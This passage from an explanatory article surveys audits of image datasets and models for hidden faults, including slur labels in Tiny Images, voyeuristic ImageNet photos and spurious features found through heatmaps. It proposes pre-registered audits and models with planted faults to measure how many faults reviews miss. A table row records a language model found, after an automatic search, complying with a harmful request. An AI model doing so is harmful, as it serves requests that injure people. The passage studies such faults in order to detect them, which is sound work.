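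The list of names was also by far the smallest part of the data. Reading 76,000 names at two seconds each would take 42 hours, and a computer can search them for known slurs almost instantly. Looking at 79 million photographs for a minute each would take 1.3 million hours. A random sample of 500 photographs would have less than a 1% chance of including any from an offensive category of average size, about 1,000 photographs.

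Harmful pictures can have ordinary labels, so reading the list of category names does not reveal them. In ImageNet, Prabhu and Birhane found voyeuristic beach photographs in categories such as "bikini". To find such pictures, they used existing models to score the images for nudity and other properties, then compiled a list by hand.

### Faults found and faults missed

The cases required very different amounts of reading, and the researchers confirmed the faults in different ways.

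| Case | What people had to look at | Fault | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse classifier | Four groups of heatmaps | Copyright mark | Adding and removing the mark in test images |
| Aeroplanes | A few groups of heatmaps per class | Strips added by software | Changing the strips in test images |
| PCX | At least 1,000 prototypes for all of ImageNet | Wrong labels, watermark, cats, blur | One misclassified picture, for blur |
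| OLMo-3-7B | One conversation, after an automatic search | Compliance with a harmful request | None by changing the data |
| Tiny Images | Up to 76,000 category names | Slurs used as labels | Visible in the labels |

None of the researchers in these cases corrected the training data and showed that retraining on it removed the fault. This test matters because a model may have learned the same behaviour from other examples, so deleting only the ones a reviewer saw might change very little.

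Case reports also can't show how often such searches succeed. Researchers seldom publish an audit that found nothing, so five published successes could come from six attempts or from 500. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026) reviews spurious features in image classifiers, medical systems and language models. Its range of examples shows that the problem is widespread, but it can include only faults that somebody found.

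The aeroplane fault is a rare recorded case of a review missing a fault. The researchers had read heatmaps for every class, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported nothing wrong with the aeroplane class. Audits would provide better evidence if reviewers recorded in advance what they planned to read and published the result even when they found no fault. Audits could also include a few models with planted faults, without telling reviewers which ones, to measure how many faults the procedure misses.
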